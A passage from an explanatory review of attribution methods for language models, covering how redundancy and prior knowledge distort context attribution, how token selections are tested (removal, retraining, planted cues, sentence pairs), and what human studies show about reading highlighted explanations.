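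More copies of the fact make this worse. If there are five copies and any one is enough, each copy matters only when the random draw has removed the other four, which happens one time in 16. Each copy's weight falls to about 0.26, and the penalty may then reduce it to zero. The fact that determined the answer can then rank below an unrelated sentence that has a small effect of its own.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) worry about the opposite error, in which repetition makes a claim look better supported than it is. In their example, two people tell a traveller to turn left to reach a café, a third says to take the second right, and the traveller turns left. They argue that an explanation should mainly credit the first person, because the second added nothing new and the third gave different advice.

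Their method, RISE, scores a passage $C_i$ by the information it provides about the output $\hat{T}$ beyond what the remaining passages provide:

$$\text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i; \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j; \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus j}) + \varepsilon}$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, $C_{\setminus i}$ is all the other passages, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Sengupta and colleagues report that their explanations are more stable than those from removal-based methods when redundant text is added.

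But the formula doesn't credit the first person in the café example. Sengupta and colleagues prove that two passages both score zero if they are exact copies, because neither adds anything to the other. In Maria's case, both copies of the 20-day rule would get no credit, although the answer depended on the rule. Adding an exact copy reduces the original's score to zero, which contradicts Sengupta and colleagues' claim that redundant text leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged. RISE can show that a passage is dispensable as long as the others remain, but not that the model made no use of its content.

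Averaging over possible replacements has a similar effect. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of an answer $r$ given the prompt $p$ with its probability when the token at position $\mu$ could be any token in the vocabulary:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at position } \mu)\; P(t \mid \text{the rest of the prompt})}$$

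If the rest of the prompt makes the original token 90% likely, the sum is at least 0.9 times $P(r \mid p)$. The score therefore can't exceed log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, even if the model would never have given this answer with any other token in that position. A number that appears twice in a prompt is often predictable from the rest of the prompt.

Redundancy also shows up in real measurements. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B questions about computer security, each with six relevant passages. When the model read only the passage that ContextCite ranked first, it achieved 57% of the accuracy gain it got from the full context. Removing that passage from the full context reduced the gain by only 7%, presumably because the other passages contained much of the same information.

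One remedy is to group passages that state the same fact and remove each group together. In the example with two copies of the rule, removing both lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, which shows the rule's full effect. Somebody still has to find the groups. CAMAB might help, since it tracks how its estimates for different passages are related, and Pan and colleagues show a case where these relations reveal passages that can replace one another.

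### Facts the model already knows

A model's own knowledge can make up for a missing passage, as a second copy of the passage would, but it can't be removed from the prompt. Suppose a document says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model gives the correct answer with a probability of 0.97. Without the document, the probability is still 0.95, so the log-probability drops by only 0.02. For a model that had never learned the fact, the probability might fall from 0.97 to 0.02, a log-probability drop of 3.9. How much the document appears to matter therefore depends on what the model already knows, even when the document and the answer are the same.

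Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling what the models knew. Each of their 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from a collection they later trained the models on and three from a collection they held back. They ranked the passages with four attribution methods before and after this training. The rankings agreed by only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that mainly reflects the top ranks. After the training, the scores of the three methods based on the answer's probability shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's barely changed.

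Two random orderings of six passages would score roughly a third on this agreement scale, so the lowest results are hardly better than chance. Some of the disagreement may come from unstable rankings rather than new knowledge. Training a second set of models on unrelated text would help distinguish these explanations.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training collection. They reasoned that a relevant passage with little effect was probably one the model already knew. Their best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. They had to design their own rules for turning scores into labels, because none of the methods was made for this task. Still, a low score alone doesn't show whether a passage is irrelevant, is repeated by another passage or contains what the model already knows.

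They regard the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports an answer does so whether or not the model already knew the fact. But if the aim is to measure reliance, the scores should change. A model that has learned the capital of Australia can name it without a document, so the document's score should be near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend context attribution to work this way, giving no part of the prompt credit when a statement comes from the model's own knowledge. Deleting the document as useless would still be a mistake, because a person may need it to check the answer.

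Running the model once more without any documents would help explain small scores. If the answer is almost as likely as before, small scores mean that the model didn't need the prompt for it. CAGE's scaling hides how small the scores are. If two passages have effects of only 0.01 and 0.03, CAGE converts them to shares of 25% and 75%, and the prompt seems to account for the whole answer.

### Sources that the model names itself

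Many assistants put citations next to their statements. The model usually generates these citations as part of its answer, so they can be wrong in the same ways as the rest of the answer. Researchers normally check whether the cited passage supports the statement, but this doesn't show whether the model relied on the passage.

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to judge 1,200 answers with citations, written by four models released in 2024. The annotators traced 87.0% of the statements to the retrieved documents and 3.1% to the model's own knowledge. They gave the highest of five grades to 62.0% of the citations they rated. When grading, they also considered whether a better source was available. For example, a physics book is a more credible source on inertia than a film script, even if the script explains it correctly.

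The annotators worked from the text and didn't rerun any model. If a fact appeared in a document, they counted it as coming from there, even if the model would have written the same sentence without the document. The 3.1% therefore doesn't estimate how often the models answered from memory. A citation with the highest grade can be very helpful for checking a statement even if the cited document had no effect on what the model wrote.

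Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared models' own rankings of important input text with rankings based on removing text. They asked two models to summarise news articles and then rank numbered parts of each article by importance to the summary. MExGen's variant of LIME produced the removal-based rankings. For each ranking, they removed the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the summary changed. A higher score in the table means that removing the top-ranked parts had a larger effect.

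| Dataset | Model | Measure of change | Removal-based ranking | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | Probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | Text similarity | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | Text similarity | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | Probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | Text similarity | 11.9 | 8.9 |
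| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | Text similarity | 14.1 | 13.5 |

The models' own rankings did worse every time, but DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than Granite, came close on the CNN/Daily Mail articles. It equalled the 13.5 that MExGen got by removing one part at a time. This may be weak evidence that the model can identify what it relied on. Pan and colleagues point out that news articles put key information in predictable places, so a model could score well by guessing which sentences would matter to any summary. The comparison also favours MExGen, because it built its ranking with the same measure of change that the researchers used to test it.

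Two tests from 2026, both described earlier, also had mixed results. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, the order in which a model named features carried some information, but in *Did the Model Use That?*, a model often named passages that had made no difference. Together with the summarisation results, this suggests that models are better at ranking influences than at recognising when something had no influence. However, the studies used different tasks and models, and none tested ordinary citations in long answers.

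Developers can also train models to cite the passages whose removal affects their statements. Trinh and colleagues mention SelfCite, a 2025 system that rewards good citations using attribution scores, and warn that such rewards have the same problem with prior knowledge. If a model already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, removing the document containing that fact has almost no effect on its answer, so the model gets little reward for citing the one passage a reader could use to check it.

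## How can one test whether the selected tokens are the right ones?

Nobody has the true list of tokens that a model relied on. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who had it wouldn't need a method to estimate it. Human annotations can't replace it, because they measure how plausible a selection looks to people. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and a method can pass one and fail another. They remove the selected tokens and see whether the output changes, retrain a model without them, plant a cue that they know the model uses, or change a single word and look for the effect.

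### Removing words from a model that never saw gaps

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness compare the output for a full text with the output for a text with gaps. Ordinary training includes few or no texts with gaps, so these inputs are out-of-distribution. Suppose that masking any ten words of a film review lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.20 because the classifier handles gaps badly. A selection of ten words with a comprehensiveness of 0.25 then looks important, but masking any other ten words would also have given a score of 0.20.

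Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe the problem differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the tokens clearly causes the change in output, but people misinterpret that change. Their example is a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. An explanation that replaces the word with a mask token compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask, which never appeared in this training. The output for the mask depends largely on the random starting values and the training settings, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

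Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Inserting a mask token and blocking attention to the removed tokens lowered accuracy the least. Drawing replacements from a language model regularly lowered it by over 10 points more than the best method did. Hase and colleagues treat a larger loss as a sign of a stranger input, but a plausible replacement can also be evidence for the wrong label, so this result doesn't settle whether texts with such replacements are strange to the model.

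Their remedy is to train the model on texts with gaps as well as full texts. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on full texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of removing tokens almost disappeared.

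The training also changed the scores of explanations. The table shows results, in percentage points, for a simple search that tries many random selections and keeps the best-scoring one. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
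| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | −1.5 | −1.2 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | −7.4 | −6.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

On SNLI, the search found selections that made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. When the model had been trained on text with gaps, the best selections left it 15 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to get from a model that isn't used to gaps, because some incomplete text happens to push its confidence close to 0 or 1.

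That may not explain the whole difference. A model trained on inputs with gaps also learns to use other evidence when a key word is missing. This would lower comprehensiveness because the model actually depends less on each word. Either way, the new scores apply to the new model, so they can't correct an explanation of the old one.

Scoring random selections too is a safeguard that takes less work. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT on one collection of reviews and tested explanations on others. Many scores were higher on the unfamiliar text, though they had expected lower ones. For a model trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, the comprehensiveness of a method called DeepLift rose from 0.16 on other Yelp reviews to 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews. But random selections rose from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's lead stayed at 0.04. The model was easier to disturb on film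 reviews, and the explanations were no better. With a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on groceries, attention weights scored 0.22, below the 0.27 for random words. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients scored 0.51 and beat random selections in every comparison.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar gaps by training a new model for each test. Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), uses images and works as follows:

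1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under examination.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results. The more accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a standard network was right 76.68% of the time. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced this to 0.5%. Training a new network on images with 90% of their pixels replaced raised accuracy to 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images, not from lost information.

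Three popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, seemed to work in tests without retraining. With retraining, removing the pixels they ranked highest did less damage than removing random ones. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which add noise to an image many times and combine the resulting gradients, did far better than random.

But ROAR doesn't test the model that the explanation was about. Suppose a film review classifier relies on "superb" and ignores "wonderful", and a method correctly ranks "superb" first. If we delete "superb" from all reviews and train a new classifier, it may learn to use "wonderful" instead, and accuracy will hardly fall. The method then scores poorly even though its ranking was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, so they test several levels of removal. A large drop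 still suggests that the removed inputs were informative, but a small drop can mean either that the method was wrong or that the remaining inputs contained similar information.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as additional cues. This is another form of the encoding problem, in which the choice of what to remove can reveal the label. For example, if a method removes the opening words of positive reviews and the closing words of negative ones, a new classifier can predict the label from the position of the gap.

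In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) describe another problem with ROAR. They altered importance maps with transformations that used neither the model nor the data. By the data processing inequality, these transformations can't add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR score. Song, Cha and Seo trace this to a bias towards blurry maps, which lead to the removal of solid patches instead of scattered pixels. They found the same pattern in ROAD, a variant of the benchmark. One likely reason is that a network can guess an isolated pixel from its neighbours but not a whole patch. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the gaps may explain part of their success. A similar bias seems possible for text, where a missing word is usually easier to guess than a missing sentence.

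### Subsets that mean nothing to people

Some selections easily pass a removal test but make no sense to a human reader. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure they call input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word of an input as long as the model's answer stays the same. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" After input reduction cut the question down to "did", the model still gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

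This was typical. Questions about passages shrank to 2.27 words on average, and questions about pictures to 2.30. People who saw the reduced questions scored 32 out of 100 on passages and 41 on pictures, while people who saw the originals scored 81 and 76. When asked to choose between a reduced question about a passage and a random selection of the same length, people preferred the reduced one only 54% of the time.

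Such results may mean that the model relies on cues that people find meaningless, or the test may have produced the strange subset by leading the model to inputs that training had not prepared it for. Feng and colleagues lean towards a version of the second explanation, since they attribute the high confidence to training that never teaches a model to be unsure. They also shortened only the question and left the passage or picture in place, so a model that must always pick an answer could choose the most prominent one.

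In one example, a passage says where two American football teams practised, and the question asks where the Broncos did. "Broncos" was the first word removed from the question, and the model's answer and confidence stayed almost the same. Since the rest of the question was intact, this is fairly good evidence that the model had not used the team's name. Further removals reduced the question to "did practice Super?", and the model's answer to that is much weaker evidence of how it read the original.

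To test their explanation, Feng and colleagues gave the models further training that maximised

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers to ordinary inputs $x$. In the second, $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced input, and the entropy $H$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the reduced questions about passages grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. On SNLI, the reduced sentences grew from 1.50 to only 2.20 words. The shortest subsets had therefore depended partly on model behaviour that could change with little effect on accuracy on ordinary inputs.

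Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue for the first reading in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They applied the search for sufficient input subsets, which Carter had earlier used on beer reviews, to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They kept the 5% of pixels that the search ranked highest, and four volunteers who saw only these pixels named the right class 19% of the time. The researchers call it overinterpretation when a model finds strong evidence in such a subset. They then trained new networks on the remaining pixels alone, to see whether these contained real patterns or merely exploited the first network's overconfidence. These are the results for one of their designs:

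| What the images contain | Accuracy of a network trained on full images | Accuracy of a network trained on images of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| The 5% chosen by the search | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| A random 5% | 10.0% | 50.3% |

The researchers conclude that the chosen pixels contain statistical patterns that carry over to new images, so the subsets aren't just an artefact. But this argument has a gap, because the search had access to the full image and chose pixels that supported the first network's predicted class. The choice of pixels can encode that prediction for the new network, as a single pixel did in the experiments on encoding. Using the predicted class instead of the true one avoids leaking the correct label when the first network is wrong, but the two classes match 92.5% of the time, so the correct label can still leak in most cases.

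The last row is safer evidence, because a random choice of pixels conveys no information in itself. A network trained for the purpose still recognised half of the images, five times the rate of guessing. So a few scattered pixels do contain information that people can't easily use. It is unknown how much of the remaining 42 points comes from the chosen pixels and how much from the act of choosing them. An evaluator trained on random selections, as in EVAL-X, could help separate the two.

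Carter and colleagues also found that one network classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained on the same images from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. They take this to mean that the data contains many patterns and each network learns different ones. Hase and colleagues would also expect this result if random starting values determined how a network treats nearly empty inputs.

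There is less evidence of this kind for text. In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models with 15%, 40% or 80% of the tokens masked and tested them on tasks such as finding code that matches a description. With 80% masked, BERT kept more than 90% of its performance. Li and colleagues consider this overinterpretation because people can't understand the remaining text. But one distinctive term may be enough to find the right code, and a model that uses it isn't necessarily relying on a strange cue. Both explanations are probably partly right, and a strange-looking subset can't show which one applies. A better check is to undo the deletions gradually and see whether the same words still matter when the text is nearly complete.

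### Planting a cue

If researchers can't find out what a model relies on, they can train one to rely on something they chose. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this into a test for methods that score tokens. Bastings had earlier worked on select-then-predict models with partly open gates. The new procedure starts from an ordinary dataset, such as film reviews:

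1. Invent a token that doesn't occur in the data, such as "#0" for negative and "#1" for positive.
2. Copy some of the reviews, insert one of these tokens at a random place, and set the label to match the token, whatever the review says. Add the copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on reviews that all contain the planted token. The first model should be right nearly every time and the second should do no better than chance.
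5. Ask each method to rank the tokens for the first model, and check whether the planted one comes first.

They also planted two harder cues. In one, the token indicates the label only if a second special token is present. In the other, "#0" before "#1" means negative and the reverse order means positive. They put single tokens from these pairs into ordinary reviews, without changing the labels, to keep the model from treating every text with a special token as artificial.

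The fourth step worked almost perfectly. Across three datasets and three kinds of cue, BERT models trained with the cue scored at least 99.7% on such texts, while those trained without it scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. Accuracy alone doesn't prove that the planted token outweighs every other word, so Bastings and colleagues also tried texts where the cue contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

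Each method then gets two scores. The first, precision, is the share of the top k tokens that were planted, where k is the number of planted tokens. The second is the rank of the last planted token. If the two planted tokens are "#0" and "#1", and a method ranks them first and seventh, its precision is 0.5 and its second score is 7.

Small choices in setting up a method mattered a great deal. The study includes six versions of a plain gradient method and eight of integrated gradients. The plain gradient versions differ in whether they start from the probability or the raw score behind it, and in how they combine the numbers for each token. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple cues, while a method that other researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Knowing only that a tool "uses integrated gradients" is therefore not enough to judge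 it.

This is the only test here with a nearly certain right answer, because the planted cue is artificial. "#0" has no synonyms and no meaning apart from the label, which it predicts with complete reliability. An ordinary word like "superb" is weaker evidence, and "wonderful" can replace it. A method that misses "#0" is unlikely to be much use for finding shortcuts of this kind, but one that finds it may still miss an ordinary word that slightly changes the prediction. The planted cues are also all specific tokens, whereas a model could rely on a property such as the length of a review, which no highlighted word would correctly identify.

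### Comparing sentences that differ in one word

Researchers can also start from a word that ought to matter and check whether it does. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". One prompt contains both sentences and correctly labels the first grammatical and the second ungrammatical. Another prompt swaps the sentences, so the labels are wrong. A model that has learned the rule should assign a higher probability to the first prompt, and most of the difference should arise at the words that distinguish the sentences, which the paper calls pivotal tokens.

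They measure how unexpected each token is by its perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by its probability. If "herself" has a probability of 0.5 in one prompt and 0.1 in the other, its perplexity is 2 in the first and 10 in the second, a difference of 8. They add up the absolute differences for all tokens and calculate what share comes from the pivotal ones.

The study covered four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and tasks on grammar, word meaning, ambiguity and stereotypes. Pivotal tokens consistently contributed more than other tokens. But high accuracy didn't mean that pivotal tokens made up a high share of the difference, so a model could choose the right prompt even when the difference wasn't where the researchers expected it. According to the abstract, pivotal tokens never fully explain the difference, but in the detailed results they sometimes did for ambiguous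 sentences. For grammar, word meaning and stereotypes, the paper reports a maximum share of about 50% and concludes that the models also use other cues.

That figure may come from the formula for a second measure, which subtracts the median share of all tokens from the average share of the pivotal tokens. The examples for these three tasks have exactly two pivotal words, one in each sentence. If two pivotal tokens account for the entire difference, their shares add up to 1 and average 0.5, so 50% could be the highest possible score.

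Repetition is another likely cause of differences elsewhere. The second sentence in each prompt repeats most of the first, which makes its words easy to predict. When the sentences are swapped, "Katherine" becomes easier to predict in one sentence and harder in the other, even for a model that has learned no grammar. Prins and colleagues tested strings of made-up words in which a single real word should have explained nearly everything, but its score on the second measure peaked at about 0.6. They suggest that the rare made-up words have unstable probabilities. Repetition could have the same effect.

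Using perplexity makes rare tokens very influential. Halving a probability of 0.5 adds 2 to the perplexity, while halving a probability of 0.001 adds 1,000. Prins and colleagues chose perplexity to catch such spikes, but it means one unusual token can outweigh the rest of the prompt.

Even without these problems, the test would show where the text is unexpected to the model, but not which words made it unexpected. The jump occurs at "himself" but depends on "Katherine". Replacing "Katherine" with "Robert" would test whether the model relied on the name.

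### Do the methods agree?

Different methods can give opposite results for the same model and text. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a BERT model classifies a sentence that mentions "eastwood". One gradient method ranks this word highest, two other methods rank it lowest, and integrated gradients ranks it in between. Somebody checking whether the model is biased towards particular names could not tell from these four rankings.

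In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) compared eight methods on six older text-generating models from the GPT and OPT families, with up to 6.7 billion parameters. No method was best everywhere. On a version of comprehensiveness where 0 means no better than random, LIME averaged 2.09 for GPT-J and −1.48 for the largest OPT model. Their own method, also called ReAGent, replaces random sets of tokens with likely alternatives and raises the scores of tokens whose replacement lowers the probability of the next word. It did best in most comparisons, but it selects tokens in much the same way as the measure tests them.

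One of their tasks has a known answer. A prompt mentions Japan, adds an irrelevant sentence and ends with "I was staying in the capital", so the next word should be "Tokyo". A good selection should include "Japan" and leave out the irrelevant sentence. The table compares three results for the smallest GPT model.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (0 = random) | Selections that include the key word | Selections free of irrelevant words |
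|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 4.01 | 93% | 71% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 100% | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.83 | 99% | 50% |
| Gradient times input | 1.79 | 47% | 47% |
| Attention traced through the layers | 0.49 | 36% | 93% |
| Attention, average of all layers | −0.23 | 94% | 71% |
| Attention, last layer | −0.28 | 90% | 75% |

Averaged attention looks no better than chance in the first column, but it finds the key word more often than ReAGent does. Gradients multiplied by the input do well in the first column but miss the key word half the time. Zhao and Shan used another method to set the length of the selections, which may have favoured some rankings. The last two columns are also a fair test only if the model relied on the words a person would. Still, a developer who chose a method by its score in one column could easily end up with one of the worst in another.

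Newer models don't remove the problem, as the comparison of ContextCite and AttriBoT on Qwen3-8B showed. The surest way to get a high score on a measure is to search for the selection that maximises it. Hase and colleagues gave several methods the same amount of computation, and LIME scored worse on sufficiency than the best of many random selections in 9 of 10 comparisons. Only their own search, which starts from ten random selections and improves them through small changes, consistently beat random search. This shows that their search is good at finding selections with high scores, but whether those selections are better explanations depends on whether the score measures what the reader wants to know.

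Some questions about a model can't be answered from a list of scores, however good the method. Prins and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bilodeau and colleagues, *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, among their reasons for avoiding such scores. The film review example can be extended to show one limit. "Superb" and "wonderful" each have a Shapley value of 0.275, although removing either one alone lowers the probability by only 0.05. Suppose a second classifier existed in which each word contributed 0.275 regardless of the other. Its Shapley values would be the same, but deleting "superb" would lower the probability by 0.275. A reader couldn't tell from the scores which classifier produced them or what removing the word would do. Running the model twice more, once without "superb" and once without both words, would be enough to tell the two classifiers apart.

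## What do people learn from seeing the selected tokens?

Removal tests don't involve people, so a selection can do well in them and still teach a person nothing. Whether it helps also depends on the person's task. A doctor who uses a model to assess patients might want to predict how it will handle the next patient, notice when its answer about the current patient is wrong, or discover that it relies on something it shouldn't, such as the name of the hospital. A display that helps with one of these tasks can be useless or even harmful for another.

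### Ways of showing a selection

Suppose a model receives the prompt "The 9:15 train is cancelled on Sundays. Today is Saturday. Is the 9:15 running?" It answers "No", which is wrong. Suppose also that a perfectly faithful method finds that the model relied only on "9:15" and "cancelled". Here are two ways to show this:

| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Highlights in the full text | The **9:15** train is **cancelled** on Sundays. Today is Saturday. Is the **9:15** running? |
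| Selected words alone | 9:15 … cancelled … 9:15 |

The selected words alone seem to justify the answer. In the full text, a reader can see that the model ignored "on Sundays" and "Saturday", and may notice the mistake. But the reader has to read the unmarked words too, which takes a long time if the document is an article on a clinical trial.

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the selected words. Highlighting those words in the full text can mislead readers, who may assume that the predictor also processed the unmarked words but didn't rely on them. Showing the selected words alone represents the predictor's input more accurately.

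Whole sentences are easier to read than fragments, but showing larger units can make a model seem to have used more of the input than it did. In this example, the display would show "The 9:15 train is cancelled on Sundays", and a reader would probably assume that the model had taken the day into account.

Shaded scores avoid a strict cutoff, so a pale "Saturday" could show that the word had a small effect. But even the darkest word in a text may have almost no effect. Shading also colours each word separately, so it can't show that "superb" and "wonderful" in the film review can stand in for each other.

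Separate views for each layer or head preserve differences that an average would hide. But the model in the TRIM-KV study had 288 separate lists of retained tokens, more than anyone would want to read. Someone has to choose a few views, and readers don't see the rest.

When a model generates an answer, each output token can have its own scores for the whole prompt. A heatmap can show these scores in a grid, with input tokens along one side and output tokens along the other. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a website with such a heatmap and two other kinds of analysis, and tested it on 18 computer science undergraduates. Participants gave the heatmap's ease of use a median rating of 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study. They rated the pages for the other analyses significantly higher. One of those analyses traces information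 through the model layer by layer, so the technical subject was probably not the only reason for the heatmap's low rating.

The website also has a second language model describe each picture in words. For the three methods of scoring tokens, an automatic check confirmed 181 of the 204 factual claims in these descriptions, so about one in nine failed. Novice and expert participants both answered at least 95% of the comprehension questions correctly on average. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the descriptions made up for a lack of experience. But the questions may have been easy, and 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of experience.

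### Misreading the colours

Readers can misjudge a word's importance even when its shading is exactly right. Schuff and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed shaded texts to crowdworkers without special training and asked them how important the words were. The shading already showed each word's importance, but the ratings also depended on word length, sentence length, the scores of other words in the sentence and how many such texts the person had already seen. These distortions appeared in several tasks, languages and display styles, although they weren't identical in each.

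*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated part of this work, using Wikipedia texts shaded with SHAP instead of short restaurant reviews shaded with integrated gradients. It again found that people's interpretation of a word's shade is affected by word length, capital letters, the word's grammatical role and the text's position in a series of 150, and it also found an effect of neighbouring words.

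The same effects appeared when the researchers shaded the words at random. Random shades contain no information about any model, so the distortion must come from how people read the display, and not from any correct background knowledge that long words matter more to a model. In the train example, "cancelled" and "9:15" could have the same score and still seem unequally important because one is longer.

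Schuff and colleagues also present two ways to correct such biases, and show that they can compensate for word length and repeated exposure. If readers overrate long words, for example, the software could shade those words a little lighter, but the colours would then no longer match the scores that the method produced. A correction based on crowdworkers may also be wrong for doctors or programmers, since the distortions varied between settings. The researchers recommend testing a display with its intended audience and task before trusting it.

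Correcting the colours can only help people read the scores accurately, not decide what to conclude from them.

### Predicting what a model will do

If people understand why a model gives its answers, they should be able to predict the answers it will give next. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In one version of the test, the participants

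1. studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions,
2. predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs,
3. studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and
4. predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

The explained examples were different from the test inputs because an explanation can give away the answer. LIME, for instance, shows word weights that add up to the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs by whether the model was right or wrong. Otherwise, people could have done well by working out the correct label and assuming the model had predicted it.

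In the other version, participants saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output after a small change to the input. They did this before and after seeing an explanation of the original output. This version comes close to testing whether people know what the model relies on. Someone who has learned that a classifier relied on "superb" should be able to guess its output when the word is changed to "decent".

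The study covered short film review excerpts and census records, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. It compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gave weights for five words or features.
- Anchor gave a small set of words or features that would nearly always lead to the same prediction, much like a sufficient subset.
- The prototype method showed a similar known case, with importance scores for up to six words or features.
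- The decision boundary method showed a series of edits that would flip the prediction.
- The composite combined the other four.

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% for census records. The table combines both versions of the test and shows the change in percentage points afterwards, with 95% margins of error.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
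|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

None of the explanations clearly helped with text, but LIME helped with census records. This is perhaps because every census record has the same features, so learning a feature's weight from one record is useful for the next, whereas the words that mattered in one film review may not appear in another.

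The margins are wide enough to allow a 10-point gain from LIME on text, so the study doesn't show that selected words are useless for prediction. But it may overstate the gains, because everyone received some kind of explanation in the third step, and part of any improvement could come from seeing the examples a second time.

Hase and Bansal also split the results by test version instead of by dataset. Only the prototype method had a significant effect, raising accuracy by 9.5 points (± 8.6) on inputs with small changes. LIME and Anchor each raised it by about 5 points, which could be due to chance. Across both splits, two of the 20 comparisons were significant. If no explanation had any effect, chance alone would produce one significant result on average, so neither finding is very secure.

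The models were small classifiers by current standards. *Proto-lm* (2023) ran a similar test on a language model that classifies texts by comparing them with prototypes. Annotators replicated more of the model's outputs when they saw the prototypes than when they saw a random baseline. But the prototypes explained the same outputs that the annotators had to replicate, so they may have revealed the answers without teaching the annotators how the model would treat a new text.

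### Noticing that an answer is wrong

People who use a model's answers usually care more about knowing which ones to reject than about predicting them. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlights help with this. In HoT, short for "Highlighted Chain of Thought", the model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses them. Software turns the tags into colours, so a number in the answer has the same colour as its source in the question.

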